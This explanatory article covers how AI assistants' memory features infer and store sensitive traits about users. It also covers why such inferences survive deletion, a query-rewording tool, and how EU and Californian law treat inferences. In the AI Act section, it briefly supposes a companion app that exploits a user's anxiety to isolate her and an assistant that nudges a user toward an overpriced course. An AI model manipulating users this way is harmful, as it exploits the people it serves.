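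Suppose ChatGPT's profile of Hannah records that she has been depressed since her sister fell ill, but the summary she can see includes only that she is supporting a family member. The summary is true, so she has no reason to correct it. The profile could still affect the advice she gets about work.

Asking the assistant what it has stored is not a reliable alternative. Ellis found that Gemini answered this question inconsistently and sometimes left out stored information.

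Claude's list of topics seems closer to what is stored, since Anthropic says it contains everything Claude remembers. But on paid plans Claude can also search old chats, and any conclusion it draws from them while writing an answer might never appear in the list. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page mentions a label that distinguishes entries the user stated from those the system inferred, so users have to work that out from memory.

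### Why an inference can outlast the chat it came from

When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, the memories Claude drew from it remain until the user deletes them too. Claude's older system, as Anthropic described it in August 2026, removed deleted conversations from its combined summary and updated the summary within 24 hours. Users of the new system can edit each memory separately, but they have to remove more of the leftover information themselves.

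Deleting only the memory can fail too, because the assistant may infer the same thing again from the chat. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete the memory, the chat and any uploaded files that contain the information, and to disconnect any app that contains it. Google gives similar instructions for facts that Gemini finds in a connected app. If the user only disconnects the app, the fact may remain in a past chat, and if they only delete the chats, Gemini may find it in the app again. Even after someone deletes an email or photo from the app, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

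A habit or trait is harder to delete than a fact because it may depend on many chats. Suppose an assistant starts with a 5% chance that any user has a depressive illness, and each of Hannah's four chats triples the odds. If the chats are independent evidence, the odds rise from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. Deleting one chat should lower the odds to 27:19, or 59%, and deleting two should lower them to 9:19, or 32%.

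Software can make that correction only if it has recorded which chats support the inference and how strongly. If it has stored only the sentence "has a depressive illness", deleting a chat doesn't change that sentence. PersonaTree's links between claims and events would help, but Hannah would still have to delete several chats, even if she wanted to keep some of them.

A deletion can also leave a trace. Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer say how many cats she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats. That record is harmless, but if Hannah asked an assistant to remove a claim about depression, a record of her request could still suggest depression.

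### Rewording a question before sending it

It would be easier to prevent an inference than to remove it afterwards. Dash and colleagues designed a tool for this called Attribution Shield. It uses a language model to predict what ChatGPT might remember from a user's question, and warns the user if the prediction contains anything sensitive. It then suggests a way to ask for the same help without attributing the problem to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

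The researchers had GPT-4o reword real questions from the donated ChatGPT histories. They taught three openly available models to do the same, either by training them on about 87 examples from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt. The models also predicted what ChatGPT would save as memories. Two of the researchers judged about 78% of the trained version's predictions, and 84% of the prompted version's, to be very similar to what ChatGPT had saved.

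They tested the rewordings on only about 36 questions, each of which had led ChatGPT to save a memory the first time the subject came up. GPT-4o judged whether each question or its rewording attributed less to the user. It chose the trained version's rewording 94.4% of the time and the prompted version's every time. With so few questions, the trained version's true rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%.

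GPT-4o judged only whether each rewording was more private than the original. The test didn't cover what ChatGPT would save from the new wording, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that the rewordings "prevent attribution". ChatGPT might still save something, as it did when a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

The researchers also measured how close ChatGPT's new answers were in meaning to its original ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Answers to the reworded questions scored 0.57 for the trained version and 0.63 for the prompted one, while answers to the original question without the earlier conversation scored 0.79. The researchers call these results comparable, but the rewording changed the answers more than removing the conversation did. Two researchers read the answers and judged that they stayed useful for 87% to 91% of the rewordings.

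Using single questions also makes the task easier. Someone who asks about quitting cannabis ten times in a month reveals a lot, however impersonal the wording. Some questions need personal details, as when Martin asks whether a cold remedy is safe with his epilepsy tablets. Because the tool has to read the original question, users would have to run it on their own computers or trust whoever ran it for them.

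### How the law treats an inference

European and Californian law both cover what a company infers about someone, as well as what that person tells it. The GDPR's definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, as the EU's highest court held in 2017 in a case about an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam. Background synthesis closely fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, interests or performance at work.

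Companies must give people a copy of their data on request, keep the data accurate and correct mistakes. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) describe how an assistant's memory could create an accuracy problem under the GDPR. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user is no longer allergic.

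People can also refuse some uses of their data, but how they do this depends on the company's legal basis for using it. They can withdraw consent if the company relies on it, or object if the company relies on its "legitimate interests", in which case it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU and Britain. But under legitimate interests it also lists the use of past conversations to make answers more relevant, so a user who wanted to stop both might have to withdraw consent and object.

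Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, and leaving a default setting on doesn't count. *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*, from heise online, reports that a limited form of Gemini's personalisation was on by default for users in the European Economic Area. That version would comply with the GDPR only if Google obtained consent another way or relied on a different legal basis.

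The GDPR has stricter rules for especially sensitive data, which a company usually needs explicit consent to use. In 2022 the EU court ruled in case C-184/20 that these rules also apply to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Lithuania had published officials' declarations of interests online. A declaration that named an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the court treated it as sensitive.

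The court went further in a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, when it said the stricter rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else. A false inference that a user is depressed would therefore almost certainly count as health data. A leaked draft of the European Commission's changes to the GDPR would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, but the Commission dropped that limit from its November 2025 proposal.

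California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when they are used to build a profile of a consumer. In March 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even if the company generated them itself or drew them from public records. The company doesn't have to reveal a trade secret, such as the method it used. The opinion guides courts but doesn't bind them. Since 2023, Californians have also had a right to correct inaccurate information. Their right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from them, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to delete an inference it produced itself.

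The EU's AI Act deals with how AI systems influence people rather than what they store about them. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

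A companion app that used a user's anxiety to cut her off from other people might break that law if it did her serious harm. An assistant that nudged Martin towards an overpriced coaching course probably wouldn't, because the harm might be too small. The ban also doesn't help someone whose assistant has stored a false inference about them but isn't trying to manipulate them.

### A false record of depression

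Suppose Hannah lives in Dublin instead of Leeds, so EU law applies to her, and her sister's illness is depression. The assistant left out the words "her sister's" when it saved Hannah's question about treatment. Her cancelled gym membership and dinners for one seemed consistent with depression, and the assistant's profile of her now lists a depressive illness.

Hannah would first have to suspect this. She might notice that the assistant keeps suggesting quieter jobs and ask the company for a copy of her data. The company would normally have a month to reply, or three months for a complicated request. She should ask for inferences as well as chats and saved memories, and for any available information about where they came from.

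If the assistant infers that she is depressed each time she asks about work, but doesn't store the inference, there may be no record for the company to send her. Her right to an explanation is also limited. The GDPR requires a company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A suggestion from an assistant probably isn't such a decision, even if she acts on it.

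If the company does send her the record, she can ask it to correct the mistake and, while it checks, to store the claim without using it. She has a good case, because her original message shows that she was asking about her sister. She can also argue that the company needed explicit consent to record anything about her health. Turning on a general memory feature may not count as explicit consent, particularly if nobody told her that the feature would make inferences about illnesses.

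Her case would be harder if the profile said that she was "at higher risk of depression". European regulators' guidance on profiling discusses a medical system that places someone in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the person never develops it, because it described only a likelihood. The person can add a statement, but the company may keep the prediction. Californians can similarly add a statement of up to 250 words if a company refuses to correct information about their health.

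A correction may not last. If the company deletes the false claim but keeps the chats, its software may make the same mistake the next time it updates the profile. The company could prevent this by correcting the original record to say that Hannah's sister is ill, and by blocking the false claim in the software rather than in the prompt. A note saying that Hannah does not have depression could also help, but would probably work less well because it would add the word "depression" to the model's prompt whenever the software retrieved it, and models often have trouble ignoring what is in their prompts.

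The remedy is weakest for conclusions the assistant has already drawn from the mistake. It may have added to Hannah's profile that she prefers low-pressure work and doesn't like going out in the evening. Neither claim mentions depression, so a search for that word would miss them. Hannah might not recognise them as part of the same error, and she couldn't easily prove them false, especially if she had since looked at some of the quiet jobs the assistant suggested. The company might not be able to find them either, unless it had recorded how each claim led to the next.

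Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would make the company justify the claim before using it widely. Under current law, Hannah mostly has to discover the error first. She could also delete all her chats and start again, but she would lose everything useful the assistant had remembered.

If the company refused to help, she could complain to Ireland's data protection authority or go to court. She would have little precedent to cite, because no well-known case has forced a company to correct an assistant's inference about its own user. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million, but the case was about the company's legal grounds for using personal data and its failure to check users' ages.

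A closer parallel is a 2024 complaint by the privacy group noyb to Austria's data protection authority. ChatGPT had given a public figure the wrong date of birth, and according to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, only block it, which would have meant blocking other information about him too. That error came from the model itself, and nobody can edit a model's billions of internal numbers like entries in a list. Loomba and Leong point out that an assistant's memories usually sit in ordinary storage that the company can search. A company would therefore find it much harder to argue that it couldn't correct the sentence saying that Hannah has a depressive illness.
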